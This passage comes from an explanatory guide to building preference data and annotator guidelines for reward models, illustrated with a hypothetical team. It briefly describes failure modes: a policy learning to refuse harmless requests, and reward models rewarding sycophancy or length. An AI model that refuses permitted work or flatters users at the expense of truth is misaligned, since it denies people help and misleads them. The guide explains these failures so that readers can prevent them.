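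The team can fix this by oversampling, which here means collecting more refusal pairs than a random sample would contain. It keeps the total at 10,000 pairs but raises the number of refusal pairs to 1,000 and holds out 250 of them for testing. At 70% accuracy, the standard error falls to 2.9 points. The other 750 refusal pairs are used for training, up from 180 in the original plan. Copying the original 200 refusal pairs five times would not have the same effect, because copies add no new information about the reward model's accuracy.

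The new pairs need to include cases where refusing is wrong. If the refusal is preferred in all 1,000 pairs, the reward model can learn that refusing is good in general, and the policy will start refusing harmless requests. For each dangerous request, the team could find a similar harmless one, such as asking how to "kill" a frozen computer process.

Oversampling distorts the overall test score, so the team should weight each category by its share of real use. Suppose the reward model gets 70% of the 250 refusal pairs right and 76% of 900 other test pairs. Pooling them gives 74.7%. If refusals make up 2% of real use, the weighted score is 75.9%, which is the better estimate for ordinary traffic.

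Once a first reward model exists, its mistakes show where to look for more pairs. Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on human-checked pairs, then searched the unlabelled pool for similar pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, they looked for up to eight neighbours. If it gave the right answer a probability *p* above 0.5, they looked for 8 × (1 − *p*) neighbours, rounded up, which is four at *p* = 0.55 and one at *p* = 0.95. A small team can do something similar by reading the errors on its pilot batch and writing or finding more prompts of those kinds.

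### Removing duplicates and test questions

Popular requests recur in logs with small changes in wording. Twenty versions of "write a birthday message for my boss" use up twenty labels without adding much variety. If some end up in the training set and others in the test set, the test score will also overstate how good the reward model is.

Liu and colleagues removed duplicates across all their sources by comparing the whole conversation, including both answers. This removes exact copies but keeps a repeated prompt if it comes with two new answers. A team collecting its own prompts should also compare the prompts alone. A common method is to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and keep only a few prompts from each tight cluster. A person should check the similarity cut-off, because "convert 5 miles to kilometres" and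 "convert 5 kilometres to miles" are nearly the same text but have different answers.

The team then has to remove prompts that overlap with its benchmarks, since otherwise a high score may reflect memorization. Liu and colleagues dropped every pair that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 words) with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. On manual inspection, about 23% of the flagged samples were false alarms. This filter also cannot match questions shorter than 13 words. Liu and colleagues later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, used a language model to rule out matches that were just common phrases, and found no further real overlap.

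Malik and colleagues ran the same kind of check in the other direction, comparing RewardBench 2's prompts with twenty widely used evaluations. The invented team should run the filter against every benchmark it plans to report and against its own held-out prompts. A paraphrased test question can still pass the filter, so the embedding search is worth running here too.

### Who should write the answers

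On-policy answers come from the policy or a closely related model. They matter because the reward model will have to score answers like these in best-of-N sampling and in the early updates of reinforcement learning. Models' answers also tend to follow patterns, such as opening with a compliment or ending with a list, and a reward model may score such answers incorrectly if its training comparisons included none like them.

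The published evidence for using on-policy data is weaker than the argument for it. Lambert concedes that the need for such data is "not well documented" and points to developers who collected data in several rounds, including 14 stages for Llama 2. He also cites the RewardBench 2 experiments, but those changed the starting model or replaced a whole preference dataset, both prompts and answers, so they do not isolate the effect of the answers' source.

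Answers from other models help when the policy doesn't produce good ones. If all its answers to a tax question are wrong, annotators can only pick the least wrong one. The label is still usable because "chosen" means better than the alternative, not necessarily correct, but the reward model gets no example of a correct answer. Other models also add styles that the policy doesn't have yet but may acquire during reinforcement learning.

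If a stronger model's answers win 90% of their comparisons with the policy's, the reward model can predict most of the labels by recognising the stronger model's style. Using several outside models, including some weaker than the policy, makes this harder. The team should also pair outside answers with one another and count how often each source wins in the pilot batch.

The easiest way to get different answers from one model is to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0, repeated samples are nearly identical, while at 1 the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. Higher settings produce more variation in wording and, on hard questions, in correctness. They add less variation on questions where people disagree about values.

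### When every answer takes the same view

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models' answers cover what people want. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each, chose among four answers. One was a language model's default answer. The researchers prepared the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from international values research, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security and survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

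People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models and had GPT-4o place them on the same scales. In English, the models' answers clustered almost entirely at the secular, self-expressive end, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. GPT-4o agreed with known labels 80 to 91% of the time, and errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

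In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that addresses their faith, and others want a secular one. If all the sampled answers are secular, every annotator picks a secular answer, and the dataset records a preference that half of them may not have. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because they would still have no religious answer to choose.

When the researchers sampled four answers per prompt in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Changing the temperature made no consistent difference. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single reply raised the figures to 60% and 53%, although the request didn't name those values.

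They also tested whether the wider choice helps training. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset built for diversity, and tried to steer models towards each end of the two dimensions with four methods, from prompting to reinforcement learning. All four worked poorly with the original answers, which 21 models had written, and substantially better with varied answers from a single model. The researchers then used this kind of sampling to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

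Asking a model for diverse answers makes them less on-policy than its usual ones. A reward model used for best-of-N gains little from learning to rank such answers unless the service samples candidates in the same way. The two dimensions also leave out many other differences between people. The invented team could request diverse answers to advice and opinion questions, where it wants to know what its users prefer, and use ordinary sampling for questions such as how to reset a router.

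### How different the two answers should be

A pair of nearly identical answers costs as much to label as a useful pair but teaches the reward model little, because annotators split almost evenly between the two answers and their labels mostly cancel out. Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers he was asked to compare that had almost the same content. Liu and colleagues found many pairs in which the question was vague and both answers were requests for clarification, worded slightly differently.

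Pairs with an obvious winner may do little to train the reward model to judge accuracy. Suppose one answer is a careful explanation in five paragraphs and the other is a broken sentence. The first is more accurate, longer, better formatted and more fluent, and any of those differences is enough to predict the label. The reward model will tend to rely on whichever is easiest to detect. Once that difference has pushed the two scores far apart, further training on the pair changes the model very little.

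The team needs pairs that differ in quality for a variety of reasons. In some pairs, the worse answer should be longer, better formatted or more confident. The set should also include some close calls, particularly for best-of-N, where the top candidates come from one policy and are often similar.

### Choosing pairs by predicted quality and uncertainty

A partly trained reward model can help choose which answers annotators compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) does this in batches. Thirty open models from 12 families answer each prompt, and an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model scores every answer. For each answer, the networks' average score is the estimated reward, and the spread of their scores measures uncertainty. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers, an LLM judge labels the pair, and the ensemble trains on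 all the labels so far before the next batch.

The invented numbers below show how much the selection rule matters. The lower and upper bounds are the estimate minus and plus the uncertainty.

| Answer | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

InfoMax, a rule based on uncertainty alone, picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. That pair is B and C, because the probability that B wins could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.92, the widest range of the three pairs. MaxMinLCB, a rule designed to find the best answer, picks A and its strongest competitor, B. DeltaUCB, one of two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, calculated as one answer's upper bound minus the other's lower bound. That pair is A and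 C, with a gap of 1.2 − (−1.3) = 2.5. Their other rule, DRTS, draws two sets of random scores that fit the current estimates, then picks the highest-scoring answer from one set and the lowest-scoring answer from the other.

To compare the rules, they trained a reward model on each resulting dataset, starting from the supervised Tülu 3 8B checkpoint, and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained the same checkpoint directly with DPO and averaged its gains on four other benchmarks.

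| How the pair was chosen | Reward model's gain (points) | DPO policy's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every answer | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 29.5 | 3.7 |

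The researchers treat differences under 2 points in the reward-model column as noise. By that standard, selecting answers by uncertainty alone was no better than random selection, and the gains came from pairing answers with a large gap in quality. MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection because it kept comparing two strong answers.

With the two Qwen models, the larger model's answer always counted as chosen, with no judge involved. This produced the best DPO policy in the table and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity. It probably learned to recognise the smaller model's writing, which is little use on a benchmark where capable models wrote many of the wrong answers. Random pairs from thirty models did much better, so large gaps seem to help a reward model only when the answers come from varied sources.

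The paper's main claim, that one-sixth of the labels can be enough, applies to DPO. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on a full set of roughly 60,000 chosen without active selection. With prompts from a Skywork dataset curated for reward modelling, the dataset's original pairs produced better reward models than pairs chosen by any of the rules. An LLM judge supplied all the labels in these experiments, and people may be less consistent.

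The invented team can use the main idea with fewer than thirty models. It could sample six answers per prompt from the policy and two from other models, score them with a released reward model, and usually send annotators one answer from near the top and one from near the bottom. For about a quarter of the prompts, it should choose the pair at random so that annotators also see comparisons that the released model's blind spots would otherwise exclude.

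### Pairs with a checkable difference

For some prompts, the team can label answers by running a program or checking them against a known answer. In mathematics, the chosen answer is the one that reaches the right result, and in code, it is the one that passes the tests. Annotators don't need to judge these pairs, so they can spend their time on prompts where only people can decide which answer is better.

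Sampling several answers from the policy provides both halves of the pair, provided the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. If the policy solves a problem with probability *q*, eight samples contain at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

1 − *q*⁸ − (1 − *q*)⁸

This is 99% at *q* = 0.5, but only 34% at *q* = 0.95 or *q* = 0.05. A team that wants many such pairs should look for problems the policy gets right about half the time.

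Constraints on form can produce pairs in a similar way. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes one poem with the constraint in its prompt and another without it. Both are stored with the constrained prompt, so the first poem follows the constraint and the second breaks it. The second poem was also worse as a poem, so a reward model could learn to prefer the first without learning the constraint.

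Malik and colleagues guarded against this when they built RewardBench 2. They added a constraint to a real prompt, sampled answers normally, and used a small program to sort those that kept it from those that broke it. They then read every item to make sure that following the constraint hadn't made the answer worse in some other way. Their other domains suggest further kinds of pair:

- For factual accuracy, they instructed models to include subtle errors in some answers. Two language models then judged each answer separately, and the researchers used it only if both gave the same verdict.
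- For staying on topic, they had a language model alter the question slightly and used the answer to the altered question as the wrong one. One real question asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong answer discusses its effects on later international relations.
- For mathematics, they found likely correct results by majority vote among many samples, then checked every item by hand because programs often misread the final answer.

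These were test items, but the same methods can produce training pairs. The team should write its own types of constraint, because training on the types a benchmark uses would make the benchmark score less meaningful. It should also compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If correct solutions are usually shorter than failed ones, the pairs will teach the reward model to prefer short answers as well as correct ones.

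A final-answer check doesn't test the reasoning, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out will pass, and the reward model then learns to score it as good. Having annotators read a sample of the automatically labelled pairs would show how common this is.

### Mixing sources and deciding how much to collect

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each of two public datasets and on both combined. The Tülu mix has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The Skywork mix, which is smaller and older than SynPref-40M, has 80,000 pairs picked from existing datasets. The scores below are for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

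| RewardBench 2 domain | Tülu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Staying on topic | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Precise instructions | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Ties | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Average | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Skywork data helped with safety and staying on topic, and Tülu data helped with factuality. Combining them gave the best average score for every starting model that was trained on both the combined data and the single sources. In most domains the combination scored slightly below the better single source, and in mathematics it scored below both. Its average was higher mostly because it avoided each source's weak domains, and also because it scored clearly higher on ties.

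The combined set was also the largest, and Malik and colleagues found that using only part of the two datasets lowered scores, so some of the improvement may come from size. But size can't explain all of it, because the 80,000 Skywork pairs beat the 270,000 Tülu pairs on average with all five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A team should therefore compare sources in each domain before adding more of any one source.

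The largest test of data quantity, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used votes from public forums. It paired replies to the same post and treated the one with more net votes as chosen. An initial comparison trained a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. On the original RewardBench, the model trained on Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites) scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3.

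That last figure weakens the case for varied prompts. Training on mathematics alone improved the reward model's judgment of general answer quality almost as much as training on many subjects. Some of what makes an answer good, such as addressing the question and getting the facts right, evidently carries over between subjects. A reward model is much less likely to learn a refusal policy or a product's preferred tone from votes on mathematics, so the invented team most needs its own pairs for those categories.

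Wang and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and followed the loss on 12 test sets:

- Models of every size got steadily better at spotting deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to the wrong question.
- On questions with a correct answer, including coding and mathematics, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones showed limited or no improvement.
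- On tests of subjective preference, more data produced no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the reward models became less influenced by style as they trained, while some of these tests favour longer or richer answers.

A team's own labels on taste may still be useful despite the flat result, because forum votes are not the preferences of any particular product's users. But the result does suggest that a large set of other people's preferences won't replace those labels. The large-scale training was most useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues then trained the models on human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs, and the improvement was greater with smaller datasets, like the invented team's.

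Adding more pairs also helps little if their quality is poor. In an early version of the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs and did not improve on the reward model they started from, whereas filtered pairs kept improving it. The invented team could train first on a public set that does well in the domains it cares about, then on its own 10,000 pairs. Of those, 6,000 might come from a random sample of real requests, 2,500 from rare but important categories, including the 1,000 refusal pairs, and 1,500 from checkable questions. No study supports that exact split, so the team should adjust it once the pilot batch shows where the reward model fails.

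## Writing the annotators' guidelines

The guidelines are the written rules that annotators follow when they choose between two answers. The reward model is trained only on the choices, not on the rules, but the rules shape the choices and so largely determine what a high score will mean. If the guidelines leave a question open, each annotator answers it in their own way, and the reward model learns a mixture of their judgments.

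Suppose the invented team's guidelines don't cover friendly answers that contain an error. When such an answer is up against a correct but curt one, 60% of annotators pick the friendly answer and 40% pick the correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the reward gap on those pairs settles where the logistic function gives 0.6:

reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The answer with the error gets the higher score, although nobody on the team decided that it should. If the team later hired annotators who split 40 to 60, the same guidelines would produce a gap of 0.41 in the other direction.

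### One pair under two rules

In the invented team's pilot, a user asks, "My recipe needs 1 teaspoon of baking soda and I only have baking powder. How much should I use?" Answer A is "About 3 teaspoons." Answer B is a cheerful paragraph that explains how the two powders differ, suggests using a little less salt, and recommends 1 teaspoon. Baking powder is baking soda mixed with a dry acid and starch, so the recipe needs more of it, and A gives the usual amount. A cake made with B's amount probably wouldn't rise properly.

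Version 0.1 of the guidelines has a single rule: "Choose the answer that is more helpful to the user." The first annotator picks B, writing that A explains nothing while B is pleasant and informative, even if the amount is a bit low. The second picks A because B's amount is wrong. Both notice the error and follow the rule, but they disagree because "helpful" can mean either informative and pleasant or accurate. Asking them to be more careful would not resolve the disagreement.

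Version 0.2 replaces the rule:

> Check the facts first. If only one answer has an error that could change what the user does, choose the other, even if it is shorter or less friendly. Otherwise, choose the answer that does more of what the user asked. Compare explanation, tone and layout only if the answers are still tied.

Both annotators now choose A and give the same reason. If 95% of annotators choose the correct answer on pairs like this one, the gap becomes ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 in its favour. A rule to always choose the friendlier answer would have produced just as much agreement, so the team can't judge from agreement alone whether it has written the right rule.

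### Whom the annotator stands in for

Annotators need to know whose judgement they are giving. They could report their own taste, estimate what the prompt's writer would want, or apply the developer's policy, and these often lead to different choices. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's data with realistic prompts, one of which sets up a chatbot called Marv that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. An annotator who dislikes sarcasm would pick the politer answer, even though the user asked for sarcasm. Another prompt asks for a summary that a second-grader can follow, but an adult reading for themselves might well prefer a richer one.

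Annotators who stand in for the user may reward agreement, because users like answers that agree with them. In a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also label the answers to it, given this risk. In its guidelines, the invented team could ask annotators to imagine the user a week later, after acting on the answer and finding out whether it was right. For the baking question, that user would choose A.

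### The criteria and which one wins

Lambert describes the instructions that buyers and data vendors agree on as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and cites the ones OpenAI released for InstructGPT as a popular example. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) provide a more recent set in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs from NVIDIA. Its annotators compared answers on four ranked criteria, and the higher-ranked criterion took priority whenever two conflicted.

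| Priority | Criterion | What annotators checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction following | Whether the answer meets every request, including implied ones, with the core request counting most |
| 2 | Correctness | Whether the claims are true and complete |
| 3 | Formatting | Whether the layout suits the answer when the user asked for no particular format |
| 4 | Clarity | Whether the answer is easy to understand and free of irrelevant material |

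The definitions cover several cases that would be unclear from the names alone. A table counts only as formatting unless the user asked for it, in which case it counts as an instruction and has top priority. Annotators prefer the answer that challenges a question's false premise, or the one that expresses uncertainty if the question has no definite answer.

Annotators who apply a rule that puts instructions above correctness literally can make strange choices. When a user asks for one sentence, they would prefer a false one-sentence answer to a true two-sentence answer. The invented team adopted the opposite order in version 0.2, under which a true statement about the wrong subject beats a useful answer with a mistake in it. Any strict ranking probably has a case like this, and the team should look for it before the annotators start work.

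New kinds of prompts need new criteria. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which has over 40,000 pairs and adds programming and 13 natural languages. For the multilingual pairs, annotators had to penalise answers in an unexpected language. For code, they also had to assess whether it had enough comments and followed an established style.

### Length, formatting, flattery and refusals

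Some features of an answer influence annotators whether or not the guidelines mention them. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, formatting habits and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth) among the biases that pass from preference data into models. He notes that people often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give annotators. None of the four criteria in HelpSteer2-Preference covers it directly. They don't cover refusals either, which mattered less there because NVIDIA had removed unsafe content from the prompts. The invented team plans to collect 1,000 refusal pairs, so it has to write its own rule for judging refusals.

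The first two rules in this table are adapted from HelpSteer2-Preference, and the other two are the invented team's. The last column is a prediction.

| Feature | Rule | What the reward model may learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Penalise material the user doesn't need. If the answers are equal in every other way, choose the shorter. | Longer answers are better |
| Formatting | Treat a requested format as an instruction. Otherwise, credit layout only if it makes the answer easier to use. | Headings and lists are good even in a two-line reply |
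| Flattery | Ignore praise for the user. Treat agreement with a false claim as a factual error. | Agreeing is better than correcting |
| Refusals | Prefer a refusal for requests on the attached list of dangerous topics. For anything else, treat a refusal as a failure to answer. | Whatever each annotator happened to consider dangerous |

A refusal rule also has to cover answers that open with a refusal but then help anyway. In an example from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to find the password to a neighbour's wifi. One answer declines and suggests sharing the cost with the neighbour. The other opens with a refusal, then moves on to how to access a network. The annotators' written criterion was that the answer should strongly discourage unethical behaviour and not suggest anything illegal, so they chose the first. An annotator who only checked for a refusal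 at the start would have called it a tie.

Annotators should also see answers as users will see them. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines require the vendor's tool to display tables and lists properly, because an annotator looking at raw formatting symbols can't judge the layout. If the invented team's assistant runs in an app that shows plain text, the annotators should see plain text too.

### Ties, two bad answers and pairs nobody can judge

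HelpSteer2-Preference did not let annotators rate two answers as equally good. The NVIDIA researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Random choices between equal answers do little harm because they cancel out, but if annotators share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, the reward model learns it. A rule to choose the shorter answer when two seem equally good replaces whatever habit the annotators share with one that the guideline writers chose.

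Telling annotators to choose the shorter of two equally good answers can also cause errors. An annotator who can't follow two answers about tax law may see no difference between them and choose the shorter one. If this happens often, the reward model learns to score short answers higher on the questions that need long ones. The guidelines therefore have to distinguish equally good answers from answers the annotator can't assess.

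Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could also mark that neither response was valid. The guidelines reserve this option for serious failures. In their example, the prompt asks for the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two answers given are 8 pm and 10 pm. The correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers dropped a pair if even one annotator marked it this way. Dropping these pairs avoids arbitrary labels but removes comparisons between a bad answer and a worse one, which a reward model will need if the policy often fails on that kind of question.

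In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues discarded any pair whose better answer the annotator could not determine. The invented team could do the same but record why, using three separate flags:

- **Equal:** The annotator understands both answers and finds no difference that matters. If this is common, the team is sampling answers that are too similar.
- **Both unacceptable:** Each answer has a serious error. If this is common, the prompts may be too hard for the policy, and the team should add answers from stronger models.
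- **Cannot judge:** The annotator lacks the knowledge, or the prompt lacks necessary information. The team can pass the pair to an expert or repair the prompt.

### When to check facts

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines instruct annotators to search the internet when they are unsure whether something is correct. Annotators may still miss false claims that are stated confidently, because readers often don't doubt them. Liu and colleagues instead required a search for every task that involved fact-checking. For code, annotators had a language model run the program and verify the result.

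The projects differ on whether annotators may use language models. HelpSteer3-Preference encouraged searching but banned language-model tools. Liu and colleagues allowed them, provided that the annotator made the final decision. The guidelines need to state one policy or the other. Otherwise, some labels will reflect a language model's judgment instead of the annotator's, and the team won't know which.

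Checking every claim in two long answers would take too long, so the invented team could ask annotators to check only claims that would change their choice if false. For the baking question, they would look up the amount but not check the remark about salt.

### Worked examples with reasons

Examples show annotators how to apply the rules, and people probably copy examples more readily than they apply definitions. The published part of the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines has four examples, one for each strength of preference and one for the case where neither answer is valid. The full document had more.

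Two of these examples could be clearer. One compares two short answers about the benefits of renewable energy and labels the first "better" because its extra information means it could be considered better. According to the definitions, a difference that comes down to personal preference should get the weaker label, "slightly better". In the other example, the prompt asks for a list with lower-case markers. The losing answer uses capitals and also makes false statements about respiration, so an annotator can't tell whether the capitals alone would have justified the label "much better" for the other answer.

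A more useful example is one where two criteria favor different answers, and it gives the rule for choosing between them. The baking question works well because the worse answer has the better tone and explanation and gets only the amount wrong. The team should add a matching example in which the friendly answer is also correct and wins, so that annotators don't conclude that short answers always win.

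### How much to prescribe

Detailed rules make annotators less likely to apply different standards by accident. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that when the training set contained pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. They left these experiments out of their main results because they had not studied them enough, but the finding makes sense. If half the labels favour detail and half favour brevity, neither predicts the choice, and accidental patterns in the data become relatively more useful for lowering the loss.

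Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how much guidance helps. They started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added pairs that annotators had checked under three set-ups. In the first, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw notes that a language model had written for each pair. The notes covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and the qualities a good answer should have, and included a guideline for that pair. In the third, annotators followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools.

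| Labelling set-up | Reward model's average score | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With guidance written for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on a different subset of pairs in each set-up. Reward models trained on the three subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain from guidance without tools may come from the subsets and is weak evidence for such guidance. The full protocol's lead is too large for differences between subsets to explain. It could come more from the search tools than from the written rules, since the test does not separate them and several of the benchmarks test factual or logical correctness, where looking things up helps most. The result also comes from one laboratory and one iteration of an eight-iteration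 process.

The case for leaving more to annotators' judgment is strongest where people legitimately differ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict protocol makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. A rule requiring a secular answer to a message about grief would hide differences among users, just as offering annotators only secular answers would. Rules also cover only what their writers thought of, and an annotator used to applying a checklist may overlook an obvious fault that isn't on it.

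Criteria can be too narrow or too loose. For the *Omni-Reward* benchmark, which covers text, images, audio and video, Jin and colleagues had annotators write their own criteria for each prompt and then judge the answers by them. They removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators disagreed in their judgments. The annotators were three computer science doctoral students working from a written guideline, so hired annotators with less training might well do worse. These percentages suggest that usable criteria are harder to write than they seem, but they come from test items with individual criteria and don't predict how many pairs would fail under a shared guideline.

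For the invented team, a rule like "the answer should be good" would be too vague, and "the answer should mention the oven temperature" would be too specific to help with other questions. The team should write firm rules about facts, instructions and refusals, because it knows what it wants there. For advice and opinion questions, it can ask annotators for their own preference and mark those pairs, so nobody later mistakes a difference in taste for an error. In Liu and colleagues' pool of 40 million pairs, language models classed about three-quarters as objective, so firm rules could cover most of a similar set.

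### Choosing the form of the label

The buttons under the two answers are also part of the guidelines, because they limit what an annotator can express. The simplest form is a binary choice, which is quick and sufficient for the Bradley-Terry loss but doesn't record how strong the preference is.

Ranking several answers at once produces more pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank 4 to 9 answers and trained on every pair in the ranking, which gives 6 pairs for 4 answers and 36 for 9. These pairs are not independent. If a labeller mistakenly puts the worst of four answers at the top, three of the six pairs are wrong.

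A strength scale records how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert compares a five-point scale, whose middle point is a tie, with the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Anthropic reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training. Both HelpSteer datasets used six levels, three favoring each answer.

Annotators can also rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5. Ratings can show why an answer lost, but they are coarser than comparisons. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated both answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then compared them. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A team that collects only ratings and converts them into pairs would lose those preferences.

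#### Comparisons and ratings on the same data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and answers, so they could directly compare the two ways of training a reward model. Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, they trained some reward models to predict the ratings and trained others on the comparisons.

They tried two ways of including the strength of a preference, written *m* and equal to 1, 2 or 3. The first subtracts *m* from the reward gap as a margin, and the second multiplies the loss by *m*:

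margin loss = −log σ(reward gap − *m*)

scaled loss = −*m* × log σ(reward gap)

Here σ is the logistic function. For a pair labelled "much better", *m* = 3. If the reward gap is already 3, the ordinary loss widens it with a gradient of magnitude only 0.05. The scaled loss has a gradient of 0.14, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. The margin loss has a gradient of 0.50, the same as the ordinary loss at a gap of zero.

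| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the multiplier | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons differed by 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Ahrabian and colleagues found a 23-point gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the much smaller difference here suggests that training problems explain much of that earlier gap.

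The ranking within the table is less certain because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark, which favours lucky results, and because differences of about a point are small. The NVIDIA group dropped RewardBench in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper because it considered the benchmark too saturated and too affected by artefacts to rank strong reward models. The comparison is good evidence that a team can choose either format, but weaker evidence that recording preference strength is worth the effort.

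Strength labels also depend on who gives them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from the vendor Scale AI most often gave the middle strength, "better". The multilingual annotators worked for another vendor, Translated, and their combined labels clustered around zero. HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. With the scaled loss, a pair labelled 2 counts twice as much as a pair labelled 1, so a difference in vendor training could make some languages count for less. Each level therefore needs a definition based on the answers, such as "much better: one answer is correct and the other is not", rather than on how strongly the annotator feels.

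#### Written reasons

Annotators for both HelpSteer datasets explained each choice. Those for the first dataset had little guidance on how to do so and wrote about 100 words on average. For the second, the researchers asked for one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words.

Training on these reasons did not help. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write the reason before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. A model of the same kind trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. They caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure.

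Annotators' reasons are more useful for finding faults in the guidelines. In the pilot, they showed that both annotators had noticed the wrong amount of baking powder, which the labels alone could not have shown. Some HelpSteer2-Preference annotators wrote that the two answers were equal although the form didn't offer that option, which suggests the form was missing something.

The researchers also had a language model sort the reasons by what they mentioned. It found correctness in 61% of them, length in 24%, stylistic qualities such as friendliness in about 6%, and agreement with the user or similarity to the user's style in just over 1%. The low figures for style and agreement may show, as the researchers believe, that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. But people don't always know why they prefer something, and few would write that they chose an answer because it flattered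 the user.

The invented team could use four buttons (A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better) and the three flags for its main labelling. It could ask for a one-sentence reason during the pilot and on the 2,000 pairs that three people label, and skip the reason on the rest to save time.

### Piloting and revising the document

The hypothetical team tests each draft of the guidelines on 60 pairs, which two team members and three annotators label separately. Half the pairs are ordinary, and half come from categories where the team expects trouble, such as refusals and questions with a false premise. All five labelers then meet to go through every pair on which anyone disagreed.

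Before changing the text, the group has to decide what caused each split. If someone clicked the wrong button or missed a sentence, the rule is fine. If someone didn't look up a fact, the checking rule may need more emphasis. If people have different tastes, the team should either leave the choice to them or make a deliberate product decision. The guidelines need new wording only if people read the same rule differently or found no rule at all. Annotators test each revision on a new set of 60 pairs, because they will remember what the group decided about the old ones.

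| Version | What the pilot revealed | Change for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Annotators split over a friendly answer with a wrong amount | Facts come before tone |
| 0.2 | A true answer to the wrong question beat a useful answer with a minor error | An answer has to address the question before its accuracy can win |
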